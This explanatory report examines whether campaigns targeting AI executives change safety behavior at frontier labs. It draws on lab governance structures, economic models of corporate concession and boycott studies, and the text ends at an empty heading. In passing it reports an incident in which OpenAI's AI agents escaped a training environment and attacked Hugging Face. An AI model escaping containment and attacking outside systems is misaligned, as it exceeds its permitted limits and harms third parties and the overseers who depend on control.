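# Whether Campaigns Targeting AI Executives Change Safety Behavior at Frontier Labs

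## What it means to target an AI executive, and what would count as success

*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on November 23, 2026 from a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Callender wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The plan relies on the risk to Anthropic's reputation. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days".

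Activists, watchdog groups and signers of open letters now regularly press the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Increasingly, they also press the executives in charge, including Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Elon Musk at xAI. Does this pressure change a lab's safety behavior? Safety behavior here means how a lab tests and secures its models, what it discloses, whether it delays training or release, and which outside checks it accepts. Researchers have studied pressure on companies for decades but pressure on named individuals far less, so most claims about executives are inferred from research on companies.

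### Corporate campaigns and the advice to personalize

A corporate campaign is an organized effort to change a company's conduct by making refusal more damaging to the company. Organizers do this through publicity, boycotts and protest, or through investors and business partners. A bank, customer or insurer that they pressure to influence the main target is called a secondary target. American unions made the use of secondary targets familiar in the J.P. Stevens campaign of the 1970s.

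An executive-targeted campaign is a corporate campaign that names, confronts or addresses particular leaders and stakes their personal reputation on the outcome. In practice, it can be hard to distinguish from other corporate campaigns. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions Callender set for ending the strike. The demands among them are addressed to Anthropic and to governments, and none to Amodei by name. By contrast, Guido Reichstadter, another hunger striker outside Anthropic, delivered a letter to Amodei in September 2025 asking for an end to frontier AI development.

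The advice to personalize comes from Saul Alinsky, a Chicago community organizer who published *Rules for Radicals* in 1971. His thirteenth rule, as listed by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, is "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it." Alinsky reasoned that officials in large organizations can avoid blame by pointing to one another. He therefore advised organizers to choose one person who could grant the demand and to keep pressing that person even when they blame someone else. He also advised putting a face on the dispute, because people do not stay angry at an institution for long, and presenting the case as entirely one-sided, even if organizers privately think it is more balanced. A hostile essay in The American Interest (2016) described the result as a politics in which every conflict needs a villain.

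Alinsky based the rule on his experience as an organizer and did not test it. The rule also depends on the target having the authority to give way and minding being disliked. Another of his thirteen rules, quoted less often, is that "the price of a successful attack is a constructive alternative." An organizer who wins the confrontation needs something specific for the target to agree to.

### Forms of personal pressure

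The mildest form of targeting is a private or open letter to a chief executive. Confrontation at a conference or public talk is harder to ignore, because the audience sees whether the executive answers. Critical dossiers work more slowly. *OpenAI Report Card*, for example, grades OpenAI on the terms of its 2025 restructuring and reports that Altman holds more than $2 billion in personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A lawsuit can also target an executive by name, and it can supply a campaign with documents whatever the verdict. Some of the material on executives' finances in *OpenAI Report Card* came out of *Musk v. Altman*.

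Dossiers are advocacy and need checking. This one lists OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, among the safety teams OpenAI has dissolved. The Financial Times had reported the same, but OpenAI disputes it and says the team still exists, as *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes.

Shareholders can also vote against directors, and protesters can go to an executive's home, which affects relatives and neighbors who have no role in decisions about AI.

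Most of these methods are lawful when people use them peacefully. Some protests break the law without violence. For example, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day its shares began trading. Threats and attacks on executives work through fear of injury, and they are crimes whatever the cause. Bystanders may still fail to distinguish between these methods, and that possibility underlies the radical flank effect, which is the effect of a movement's most confrontational groups on support for its moderate ones. Extremists may make moderates look reasonable, or they may discredit everyone who shares their concern.

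### Who can decide what at each lab

Freezing on one person makes sense only if that person can deliver, and the four leaders hold very different powers.

Musk is the clearest example of a founder with voting control. xAI is part of SpaceX, where Musk has about 85% of the votes through Class B shares that carry ten votes each. As long as he holds a majority of those shares, nobody else can remove him as chief executive or chairman, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). Three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, protested in *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* that the arrangement was stricter than those at Meta or Alphabet. CII (2026), an investors' association, objected that the extra votes never expire, and wants them to lapse within seven years unless shareholders extend them. A campaign therefore has no higher authority to appeal to, and Musk can grant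 nearly any demand and withdraw the concession just as easily.

Altman answers to a board, at least formally. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee may halt a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker explained in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Ordinarily, though, an internal group assesses the risks, and Altman or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The two boards meant to supervise that decision also overlap, with nine of the foundation's eleven directors sitting on the commercial board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

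OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. For campaigners who hope to influence Altman through the board, the lesson is that staff and investors can matter more than the directors' legal powers.

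Control of Amodei's company, Anthropic, is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chooses four of its seven directors, and a vote that the founders control settles the other three. The details are in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share that has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds this share. The founders keep its vote even if they give away 98% of their stock, and lose it only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

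So Amodei is one of seven founders when the Class F share is voted, and as chief executive he works under a board whose majority the founders do not pick. The trust's power is also limited. It acts mainly by choosing directors and, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, has no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. It is less clear who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law program on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit mandate that such questions go to the board.

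Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, a division of Alphabet. Alphabet's chief executive outranks him, and its co-founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, hold shares with extra votes, an arrangement that Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) defend in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*. Hassabis can speak publicly and argue inside the company, but he cannot commit Alphabet to a pause that its leadership opposes. Outsiders know less about the limits of his authority than about the limits of Altman's. A sympathetic statement may therefore be all Hassabis can give on his own, while the same statement from Musk would leave open why he had not also acted.

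Votes against directors, a common tool elsewhere, have little effect at any of these companies. Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary Class A shares that they generally cannot affect any election "regardless of how they vote". But if no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A holders, which would give public shareholders a real say over three of the seven board seats.

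### A scale of outcomes

Campaigners tend to announce victory at the first sign of movement. A scale with five levels makes the announcements comparable.

| Level | What the lab does | What holds it to this |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No response | Carries on and stays silent | Nothing |
| 1. Statement | Acknowledges the concern or declares an intention | Embarrassment, if anyone remembers |
| 2. Written policy | Publishes rules for its own conduct | The text, which the lab can rewrite |
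| 3. Costly action | Spends money, delays training or a release, gives up a product | The cost already paid, though the lab can stop paying |
| 4. Enforceable obligation | Accepts terms that a court, regulator or contract partner can enforce | Penalties, unless the enforcer relaxes the terms |

A concession is a public act or promise that meets at least part of a campaign's demand, and it can be at level 1 or higher. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models, is the kind of document that belongs at level 2. OpenAI's memorandum with California reaches level 4.

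The levels classify responses by form and don't measure how much good they do. Durable change is a change in conduct that outsiders can check and that lasts after attention fades or keeping it requires more sacrifice. A statement alone cannot meet that test, but a written policy can if the lab follows it even when doing so requires sacrifice. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, proposed much the same standard in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where he wrote that all AI developers should be judged by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

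A token response is a statement, policy or donation that improves the company's image without changing the conduct complained of. Most token responses sit at levels 1 and 2, but a large donation can also be one. Even a level 4 change may not last. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

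Conditional commitments, or promises to act only if others do too, are harder to classify. One example is a promise to pause development if every leading lab pauses. Mowshowitz found a conditional commitment in Anthropic's October filing, where the company presented most of its proposals for pacing AI development as steps for the whole industry. Such a promise belongs at level 1 or 2 until its condition is met. It may be sincere, since a lab that stops alone may lose ground to rivals, but it requires nothing of the lab as long as one rival refuses.

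Backlash scores below zero because it leaves the campaign's cause worse off. It can take the form of retaliation, secrecy, hardened positions or lost public support. A lab can respond with both a concession and backlash, for instance by publishing a new policy and, in the same month, telling its researchers to stop talking to outsiders. Anyone scoring a campaign has to count both.

### The attribution problem

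A lab that moves up the scale after a campaign may have planned the change already, or staff, customers, investors or government may have caused it. Christiano's appointment shows how hard these causes are to separate. OpenAI announced it on September 9, 2026, during an uproar over an incident in which its AI agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the timing as public relations. Yet the 2025 memorandum required the foundation to add a director who does not sit on the commercial board, and the deadline was about six weeks away. So the uproar could explain at most the date and the choice of person. The choice is more interesting than the date, because Christiano wrote on joining that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

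OpenAI was under other pressures in the same months. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in mid-October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents. If OpenAI had slowed a release that autumn, protesters, staff and regulators could each have claimed credit.

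Suppose a lab would make a given safety change in 30% of cases without a campaign and in 40% with one. Campaigns would then account for only a quarter of the changes that follow them ((40 − 30) ÷ 40), so a group that counted every change after its protests as a win would overstate its record fourfold. Incidents make this error worse, because a serious failure tends to prompt both protests and the company's own repairs.

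Several kinds of evidence can separate the explanations:

- Internal documents that predate the campaign can show that the lab had already decided. Court discovery and leaks are the usual way for outsiders to see them.
- Comparison with other labs helps. If a lab that nobody targeted made the same change in the same month, then a new law, a shared incident or competition is the likelier cause.
- An unusual demand leaves a fingerprint. A lab that adopts a campaign's own wording, or a measure that no regulator or customer had asked for, probably got it from the campaign.
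- Testimony from the people who made the decision is useful but slanted, since executives like to present a change as their own idea and campaigners like to present it as a surrender.
- Reversal is informative too. If the lab drops the measure once the protest ends, pressure was probably holding it in place, and the change was not durable.

Even if a campaign changed a lab's behavior, naming its leader may not have helped, because the same demand put to the company might have worked just as well. To measure the effect of naming the leader, a researcher would need similar campaigns that differ mainly in whether they single out an individual, or records of an executive's own reasoning before and after the attention became personal. Organizers name a leader when they expect that leader to be sensitive to criticism, or when milder methods have already failed, and either habit would distort a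 simple count of wins and losses.

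## Models of when a pressured company gives in

Tyler Johnston worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, an animal-welfare group, before he turned to AI. He came to think that most food companies give in when the loss they expect from withstanding a campaign (L) is at least as large as the cost of doing what the campaigners ask (C). L covers bad publicity, unhappy staff, nervous business partners and future regulation. C includes the risk of looking like an easy target next time. Johnston offered this as speculation from experience and acknowledged that both numbers are hard to estimate.

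For cage-free eggs, C, the cost of giving in, has a ceiling. A food company can change suppliers within weeks or months and pay a low-double-digit percentage more for one ingredient, so a moderately sized campaign can threaten to cost it more than that. Johnston worried that C might have no ceiling for an AI lab. If a lab believes that falling slightly behind could lose it an enormous market, almost no amount of bad publicity would outweigh the cost of slowing down. He suspected that oil companies had disregarded decades of criticism for the same reason.

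After an exchange with another advocate, Johnston became less sure. A small disruption also does more damage in a tight race, so competition raises L as well as C. Which rises faster probably depends on the demand. Publishing test results takes some staff time no matter how fierce the race is, while giving up recursive self-improvement could mean giving up the race. By Johnston's rule, competition therefore helps a campaign that makes a modest demand and can cause real disruption, but works against Callender's hunger strike, which demands a lot and disrupts little.

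### A version for one executive

Johnston's rule treats the company as a single decision-maker. The leader of a company bears only part of its gains and losses, and also has a personal reputation to protect. The rule can be extended to cover this, though the extension here is only an illustration and comes from no published model. Suppose a leader bears a share s of the company's gains and losses, and that refusing also carries a personal cost p, measured in money, which conceding would remove. The leader concedes when

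p + sL ≥ sC, which is the same as p ≥ s(C − L).

If conceding would cost the company $500 million more than holding out, a manager whose pay and stock expose them to 0.1% of that difference would lose $0.5 million by conceding. A personal cost of $0.5 million for holding out is therefore enough to change the manager's decision. For a founder with a 2% share, the threshold is $10 million. If the difference were $50 billion, which is imaginable for a lab that lost its place in the AI race, the thresholds would be $50 million for the manager and $1 billion for the founder.

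Personal pressure should work best on leaders who own little of the company, but those leaders often have the least authority. Founders can usually make larger concessions, though they also stand to lose more by giving in.

The term p should include only the personal cost that conceding would remove, so it is close to zero if critics will keep attacking the leader anyway. The formula leaves out a lot, including that some people hate being seen to yield. For them, public confrontation adds a personal cost to conceding. If that cost is large enough, naming the leader makes a concession less likely than an impersonal campaign would.

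A chief executive's convictions can matter more than either. One who believes that slowing down would hand the lead to a more reckless rival will see a concession as harmful, and embarrassment may not change that. But convictions can also help the campaign. *Managerial Contracting and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2006), by the Stanford economist David Baron, models managers who may personally want to spend company money on social causes. A leader who already half agrees with the protesters could cite the protests to persuade reluctant colleagues.

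Finally, the board may object. If a leader makes a $500 million concession to escape a personal cost, directors have good reason to reverse it or find a new leader. Shareholders can also respond in advance. In Baron's model, they choose the manager's pay contract, and tying pay more closely to profit raises s. Musk is the exception among the AI leaders, since nobody else can remove him.

### Why token responses are tempting

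Suppose a campaign would cost a company $100 million, the change it demands would cost $60 million, and a token response would cost $2 million. By Johnston's rule, the company should make the change. But if outsiders cannot tell the token response from the real change, the token response would relieve the pressure equally well at a thirtieth of the cost.

If outsiders expose the token response with probability d, and the campaign then resumes at full force, the response has an expected cost of 2 + 100d million dollars, which is less than $60 million if d is below 58%. If exposure does another $100 million of damage because the public resents being fooled, the company should risk a token response only if d is below 29%.

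If the cost of the real change rises to $600 million and there is no extra damage, the company will not make the change. It will choose between the token response and refusing, which costs $100 million. The token response is cheaper unless the chance of exposure is at least 98%. A campaign that demands far more than it can enforce should therefore expect statements and policies, and should not read them as partial progress toward the demand.

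Campaigners can respond by checking more closely and punishing what they find, but this can also discourage disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* modeled a firm that chooses which environmental facts to disclose while an activist may audit it and penalize it for publishing only the good ones. Greater activist pressure deterred this selective disclosure, but it also led some firms to disclose less, since a firm that publishes nothing about its record cannot be caught publishing only part of it. An earlier version of the model, also titled *Greenwash* (2006), identified conditions under which punishment makes a firm less forthcoming overall.

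Some businesses seem to behave this way. *'Greenhushing' is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins* (Nieto-Garcia, 2025) describes research on British service companies, including hotels, that kept quiet about their environmental efforts. Their reasons included fear for their reputation, a lack of confidence and too much reliance on certificates.

Johnston made a related argument about AI in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. He warned that a campaign meant to reward companies for being better can easily reward them for looking better instead. His example was a campaign against RSPs that ran advertisements quoting AI leaders on the possibility of catastrophe. He thought it was good that those leaders spoke openly and that labs published safety policies, even inadequate ones. If campaigners use both against the labs, executives may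 stop talking about risk, and labs may decide that publishing a weak policy brings more trouble than having none. Leaders who admit the danger would also draw scrutiny, while those who don't would escape it.

Johnston preferred how animal advocates had treated the restaurant chain Popeyes. When Popeyes made a commitment on chicken welfare, the group Mercy For Animals publicly praised the company, although its supply chain probably still involved abuse. The praise showed Popeyes and its competitors that moving first would bring some relief.

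Several readers disagreed. One, whose own view was closer to Johnston's, said the advertisers probably thought that the public ought to know if leaders believe their technology might kill everyone and build it anyway, and that the labs had already broken faith by building larger models. Johnston replied that he did not object to informing people, but did object to using the quotations to punish one lab for publishing a policy.

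Another reader wanted more punishment and more praise, perhaps from different groups. This reader thought there was almost no chance that lab heads would go quiet, because they would not want to lose control of the public discussion. Johnston answered that radicals might make moderate reform more acceptable in general without helping the particular reform they attack. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only spread the belief that the change was meaningless. The reader then retracted the comment, but conceded only that attacking a small improvement is unhelpful. Nobody in the exchange had data on whether executives go quiet under attack.

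Johnston's remedy can also run into the problem he described. Praising a lab on the day it publishes a policy rewards it for writing the policy, which is easier than following it. If campaigners withhold praise until the lab has given something up to follow the policy, a token response is less likely to earn it, but the lab has less reason to publish a policy at all.

### Who gets targeted, and why companies act early

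Baron coined the term "private politics" for attempts to change company behavior without going through government. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) presents the best-known model of such a campaign. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward for meeting it and threatens harm for refusing. The company gives in if the reward plus the harm avoided is at least the profit it would lose by complying, which is Johnston's rule with a reward added.

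The activist does not know whether the target is a responsive company, which does this calculation, or a recalcitrant one, which refuses whatever happens. Any harm done to a recalcitrant company is wasted, while the activist pays a reward only if the company accepts. In Baron and Diermeier's example, where harm and reward cost the same to produce, the best ratio of harm to reward equals the odds that the target is responsive. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the activist should threaten four dollars of harm for every dollar of reward. The activist also demands more as that chance rises, so the companies most likely to be responsive face the harshest campaigns.

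Companies therefore have a reason to seem tougher than they are. An executive who dismisses a protest may be indifferent to it or may be trying to discourage the next one, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

Being principled can attract pressure too. *A Positive Theory of Moral Management, Social Pressure, and Corporate Social Performance* (Baron, 2009) compares a company run on moral principles with a self-interested competitor. In the model, if the public cannot tell voluntary good conduct from good conduct under pressure, the activist is more likely to target the principled company, because it gives in more easily. The better activist groups, which have more money, instead target the self-interested company and get more out of it. Two hunger strikes outside Anthropic, a lab that advertises its concern about safety, fit the first pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because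 protesters have gone to other labs as well.

A company that expects pressure might improve its conduct before anyone asks, but that improvement becomes the starting point for the next demand. Baron and Diermeier found that early action prevents a campaign only if the activist can credibly promise to stop there, or if the improvement leads the activist to target another company instead. If a company expects the activist to respond to a victory by asking for more, it fights the campaign.

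Scholars of war have studied the same problem. Thomas Schelling wrote that "one more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if it carries the assurance "And if you stop I won't." Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this idea in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* by asking Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its promises of restraint were credible. Making China more powerful made its threats more credible but its promises less so, while a record of past restraint made the promises more credible. Survey answers about a foreign crisis are limited evidence of how company executives would respond to pressure. Still, the problem is probably worse for a loose movement than for a state, because Callender can promise to end one hunger strike but nobody can promise Anthropic that its other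 critics will stop.

*Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron 2016) models activists who can threaten many more companies than they have the resources to target. Each company must decide whether to improve before it learns whether it has been chosen, and many improve just in case. A stronger threat can therefore lead to fewer campaigns, because more companies have already improved. Studies that count only the results of actual campaigns would miss this effect. However, there are so few frontier labs that none can count on being overlooked.

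Some companies in Baron's model are too hard for activists to influence and simply maximize profit. Activists may still reach them through suppliers or customers. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* explains that these secondary targets are appealing because a well-known consumer brand may care much more about its reputation than the supplier doing the harm does.

Moderate groups can also benefit from the threat. In the model from *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012), companies compete harder to work with a cooperative group when a confrontational one becomes more dangerous. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016), participants played this out online as two technology companies and two privacy groups. The moderate group could work with only one company, and the radical group would attack the other. The more harm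 the radicals threatened, the more privacy protection the companies offered the moderates. Participants acting for donors also moved money from the moderates to the radicals. The experiment's rules ensured that working with the moderates protected a company from attack, so the results cannot show that moderate AI groups offer labs any such protection.

### Boycotts as a waiting game

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a boycott as a war of attrition, in which each side loses by continuing but hopes the other will quit first. If giving in would cost the company more than an endless boycott, it never gives in, and an activist who knows this stops immediately. Otherwise the boycott can drag on, and either side may quit at any moment.

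Oddly, the model implies that a boycott can be less likely to succeed when the activist cares more about the change. Suppose the boycott costs the company $3 million a year and the activist $1 million, and the change would cost the company $2 million a year. Suppose also that the company recovers none of its lost reputation when the boycott ends. If the activist values the change at $4 million a year, the boycott succeeds one time in three. If the activist values it at only $1 million, it succeeds two times in three. An activist who cares a lot will continue even when the company is unlikely to yield soon, so the company can delay. The result depends on the activist being unable to commit in advance to a long boycott.

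By the same logic, a boycott that demands more sacrifice from the activist succeeds more often, but only if the company would already lose more by refusing than by conceding. A hunger strike is a large sacrifice, but it makes refusing worse for Anthropic only if other people hold the company responsible.

The contests described in the paper ended in different ways. Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage platform in 1995 after two months of protest, during which sales at its German stations fell by as much as 40%. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup's lending to mining and logging companies from 2000 to 2004, including by picketing senior executives' homes. Citigroup eventually gave in and helped create lending standards that, by Baron, Neale and Rao's count, 80 banks had adopted a decade later. But Egorov and Harstad note that the activists were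 close to giving up when the Enron scandal damaged Citigroup's reputation and made the bank more eager to repair it. It is therefore unclear how much the pickets helped, if at all.

In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, Egorov and Harstad (2018) expect boycotts to work best where customers can easily switch. Boycotting Shell was easy because one brand of gasoline is much like another. Chatbots may be just as interchangeable for casual users, though the same competition makes it harder for a lab to slow down.

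In the model, officials who could regulate a company would rather it fix the problem itself, because supervising it costs money. So they wait, and the company takes advantage of this by delaying. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, the public benefit is three times the cost of supervision, and complying costs the company twice as much as the extra red tape from regulation would. The average wait for any change is then five years, and the change is equally likely to come from the company or from the law. If the company could not regulate itself, officials would act at once.

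Voluntary action can therefore forestall regulation even when nobody is acting in bad faith. The published version of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) found that private politics benefits activists and harms companies when there is no active regulator, and does the opposite when there is one. When a regulator is active, a boycott also works mainly by making regulation more likely. For example, years of boycotts over infant formula got no credible voluntary action from Nestlé, but India effectively banned its promotions in 2003.

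A lab's safety policy, such as a responsible scaling policy, could therefore be a gain for campaigners if no law was coming and a loss if one was close. In the model, a company's concession is permanent, but a lab can rewrite its policy, so it could get the delay while giving up much less than the companies in the model do. Separately, voluntary promises might weaken public support for a law, and experiments can test this.

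### Promises that depend on a rival

A conditional commitment can cost even less. Suppose Lab A would lose $10 billion by pausing alone, because Lab B would overtake it, but only $1 billion if both paused. A promise to pause if Lab B does would earn Lab A goodwill worth $0.2 billion. The expected cost of keeping that promise depends on how likely Lab B is to pause.

| Chance that Lab B pauses | Cost of promising to pause regardless | Cost of promising to pause if Lab B does |
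|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.55 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 20% | $8.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 50% | $5.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 100% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

If rivals have only a 5% chance of pausing, a lab gains enough goodwill from promising to pause if they do to justify making the promise. A lab that sees no value in a pause would make it as readily as one that badly wants a pause, so outsiders learn almost nothing from it about which kind of lab they are dealing with. Above 20%, the expected loss from having to pause outweighs the goodwill for a lab that sees no value in pausing, so the promise starts to distinguish the two. Requiring more rivals to pause makes the promise easier to make again, because the condition is less likely to be met. If it depends on four rivals, each with an independent 50% chance of pausing, the condition is met about 6% of the time.

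Such a promise can still be sincere, and Hassabis has spoken about a pause in roughly these terms. It could also make Lab B more willing to join. But if each lab promises to pause once the other does, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. They need a date, a definition of a pause and some way to check on each other. A lab that starts making those arrangements before its rival has agreed, for instance by letting outside inspectors see its training runs, gives much better evidence that it means to pause.

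## Statistical studies of boycotts and protests against companies

Researchers have tested parts of these models on hundreds of real campaigns, nearly all of them American. About a quarter of the boycotts that made national news won a concession from the company. It is much less clear how many companies would have changed anyway, or how many did what they promised.

### Which companies gave in

Brayden King, who teaches at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, studied 133 boycotts that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. The boycotts targeted 177 companies, and about 25% produced a concession, according to the school.

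King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined which boycotted companies conceded. Companies were more likely to concede if the boycott received more media attention, their reputation had already suffered, or their sales were falling. Media attention had the largest effect when the company's reputation had recently declined. By this evidence, OpenAI should have been more likely to concede to a campaign after its agents attacked Hugging Face than a year earlier.

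King said in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that "the typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue." Some organizers aim to damage a company's image instead. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) gives the example of the Earth Island Institute, which boycotted Heinz's StarKist tuna in the 1980s because its fishing equipment killed dolphins. The group's director did not claim that the boycott would reduce Heinz's revenue. The aim was to spoil the company's image as healthy and caring. A campaign against an AI lab might therefore work even if few people cancel their subscriptions.

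But coverage may be partly a result of success, because reporters have more to write about when a company is wavering. King's sample also contains only boycotted companies, so it cannot show how many would have made the same change without a boycott.

The 25% figure also includes both small and large concessions. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) describes a 2001 boycott of Toyota by Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition over an advertisement that the coalition considered racist. Toyota pulled the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority businesses. Pulling an advertisement takes one decision and costs little, so a success rate that includes such demands is a poor guide to the odds of getting a lab to stop training its next model.

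*Social Protest and Corporate Change* (Dixon and colleagues, 2016) examined corporate campaigns from the 1990s and early 2000s using qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by the conditions present in each and looks for combinations that regularly accompany success. Far-reaching protest helped activists when the company was highly visible, and when the protest coincided with supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny. The study also found other combinations that accompanied success, and several that accompanied outcomes favorable to the company.

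In the fall of 2026, OpenAI was highly visible, under investigation and constantly in the news, so protest probably had a better chance than usual. But the method identifies combinations of conditions without estimating how likely a campaign with those advantages is to succeed. Researchers also have to decide how much coverage counts as heavy, and a different cutoff can produce a different combination.

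### What campaigns cost companies

In King's boycott data, the target's shares fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.5% fall is $500 million.

For protests, the evidence comes from 342 events that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. Researchers used 239 days of earlier trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market. They then calculated, for each day around the protest,

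abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a is the return expected when the market is flat and b is the share's usual sensitivity to the market. Adding up the daily figures gives the total loss or gain that the market as a whole does not explain.

| Trading days around the protest | All 342 protests | 274 protests with no other major company news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before to 5 after | −1.03% | −0.40% |
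| 5 before to 5 after | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| 1 before to the day itself | −0.27% | −0.30% |

The right-hand column leaves out protests that coincided with events such as mergers, earnings announcements, lawsuits or layoffs. Excluding them removes about three-fifths of the longer-term drop. The statistical evidence is also weaker, because two of the three results in that column have Z scores of 1.90 and 1.93, just short of the usual two-sided significance threshold of 1.96. Investors probably react to protests, but the evidence supports a fall of about 0.3% better than one of 1%.

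Individual cases vary far more than that. The standard deviation of the longer-term return was almost nine percentage points, so nobody can tell from one company's share price whether a particular protest hurt it. Anthropic's shares have not yet traded for long enough to make the calculation.

Protests over labor issues cost companies about four percentage points more than otherwise similar protests, and protests over consumer issues about five and a half, though with wide margins of error. Protests that lasted several days or received longer articles also did more damage. The number of protesters made no clear difference, and neither did the number of groups involved or an accompanying boycott.

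Protests about the environment had no detectable effect of their own on share prices. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are more like environmental complaints than complaints about wages or faulty products, so they may not worry investors much. Share prices also fell less at companies that had already received a lot of press coverage, perhaps because investors already knew the criticisms. Both results suggest that protests will have little effect on the share price of a well-known AI company.

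A falling share price is also ambiguous evidence of pressure. Investors may expect the campaign to damage the company, or expect the company to give in and pay for the change. A large fall therefore does not show that conceding would now cost the company less than resisting.

Boycotted companies can also lose political support. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) found that their political action committees gave less to politicians, and that politicians returned a larger share of the donations. McDonnell and Werner think politicians fear that a company's bad reputation will hurt their own. In a later version of the research, summarized in Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell et al. found that government contracts and invitations to testify before Congress also declined after boycotts.

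The result for returned donations needs some care, since the share returned can rise simply because total donations have fallen. If politicians return $1,000 out of $100,000 before a boycott and $1,000 out of $50,000 afterward, the share doubles although no politician has become warier. McDonnell and Werner argue that refunds instead understate politicians' reluctance, because companies that expect a rejection don't offer the money.

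For a lab that wants government contracts or influence over AI law, political isolation could be worse than a small fall in its share price. But a company can lose influence without changing its conduct, and it may move its political spending to less visible channels.

### Good works instead of concessions

McDonnell and King mainly wanted to know how companies protect their image without conceding. They studied 221 cases from 1990 to 2005 in which a boycott targeted a publicly traded company, and counted the company's press releases about its good works, such as charity, environmental programs and support for the arts.

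Boycotted companies issued an average of 2.42 press releases about their good works in the six months before the boycott and 3.37 in the six months after. McDonnell and King matched each company with one of similar size and reputation that had published about as much on its good works but did not face that boycott. The average for these companies fell from 2.61 to about 2.41, so a boycott seems to have added slightly more than one press release per company. None of the press releases mentioned the boycott.

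Each additional newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of companies' self-promotional press releases by about 12%. King's earlier research found that coverage was also associated with concessions. A campaign that attracts a lot of press should therefore expect both, and should not treat self-promotion as a sign that a company is making concessions.

The best-regarded companies responded to boycotts with the most publicity, unless they had already published a lot about their good works. McDonnell and King suspect that these exceptions felt protected by their earlier publicity. Labs that often publish about safety might feel the same way, though nobody has tested this.

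Press releases issued after a boycott were not noticeably more likely than earlier ones to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. Because there were more press releases, total giving may still have risen. The data also cannot show whether companies started new projects or just advertised existing ones. Even so, praising their own charity work while ignoring the complaint is an almost entirely token response, which fits the prediction that companies will choose an easy response if it relieves some of the pressure.

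### Whether a gesture can become a foothold

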